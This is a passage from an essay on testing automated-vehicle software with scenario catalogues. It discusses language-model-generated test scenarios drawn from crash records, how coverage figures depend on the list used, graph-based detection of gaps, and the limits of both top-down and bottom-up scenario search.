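Four of the 20 scenarios produced a collision at the first attempt. All four contained work zones, three by design and one by accident, and the simple driving program under test often drove into the traffic cones. Only 9 of the 235 crashes happened in work zones, so proportional sampling would have given this category less than one of the 20 tests. Sampling theory favours extra tests in a rare category when it contains a failure, as this one did.

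The experiment included no comparison with 20 scenarios from another source. The driving program was also a basic car-following model, so an industrial system might have avoided the cones. Crash records of automated vehicles are also biased. They reflect where companies chose to operate and the software they used at the time, and they often describe another driver rear-ending the automated vehicle. Parashar and Fan considered such crashes irrelevant to their purpose and had the language model replace them.

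### Why a catalogue cannot show its own gaps

Testers usually measure coverage as the number of categories they have tested divided by the number on the list. The result depends heavily on the list. Parashar and Fan's clusters contain 11 of the 14 categories that occur in the records, so the same 20 scenarios, if all had matched their plans, would give three different figures:

| List | Covered | Coverage |
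|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Categories that occur in the usable records | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| All permissible categories | 11 of 25 | 44% |

The team left out 1,676 crashes that had readable descriptions, and none of these figures reflects them. A car backing into the ego vehicle fits no category on any of the three lists, so leaving it untested doesn't lower the coverage on any of them. A tester can see from a list which entries are still untested, but needs outside information to find entries that are missing from it.

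One way to get that information is to compare the list with real traffic. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent a traffic scene as a network in which each road user is a point and lines show who is following, beside or facing whom. Software searches the network for patterns that experts have defined, such as two vehicles in one lane with a third in the next lane. If many road users in recorded traffic fit none of the patterns, the list probably has a gap. Mühlenstädt and Bause also train a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that an unusual scene stands out even if nobody has defined a pattern for it. Both methods can reveal a gap only if the missing situation was recorded and the software represents what makes it different. A network of vehicles and lanes, for example, doesn't show that a police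 officer is directing traffic.

Even an incident on the road may not show clearly what a catalogue lacks. Suppose a driverless car enters a construction closure on a freeway and tries to get around patrol cars that are holding back traffic, but hits nothing. Its developers' catalogue might have had no entry for construction closures, or they might have tested closures but missed the conditions that caused the trouble. In Parashar and Fan's catalogue, the closure would count as a freeway with a work zone, which a single run past some cones would cover. A much finer catalogue might have a separate entry for patrol cars that block the road ahead of a closure. Whether a category is missing or merely too broad depends on how fine the catalogue is, and tests can reach 100% coverage despite either problem. A catalogue built only from crash records would not gain an entry from this incident, because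 the car hit nothing.

Defenders of top-down generation can reply that a catalogue can keep growing. Each incident on the road can add an entry, and so can a bottom-up discovery, as ASAM describes. This is a good answer to the charge that catalogues are incomplete, but entries are added only as fast as surprises happen. In Parashar and Fan's data, at least two categories occurred exactly once: a crash in a traffic circle, and one at an intersection between a vehicle turning left and an automated vehicle turning right. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next usable crash belongs to a new category is therefore at least 2/235, or about 1 in 120. This estimate also depends on future crashes resembling past ones, which is doubtful when a company moves from city streets to freeways.

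Bottom-up searches can combine known elements in ways that nobody thought to list, without waiting for crashes on real roads. Chen and colleagues' conflict search, for example, reached three new collision types from one parent scenario. But a search can't produce the freeway closure if its simulator has no patrol cars or cones. Once somebody has modeled them, a search can vary the positions of the cones and the timing of the patrol cars.
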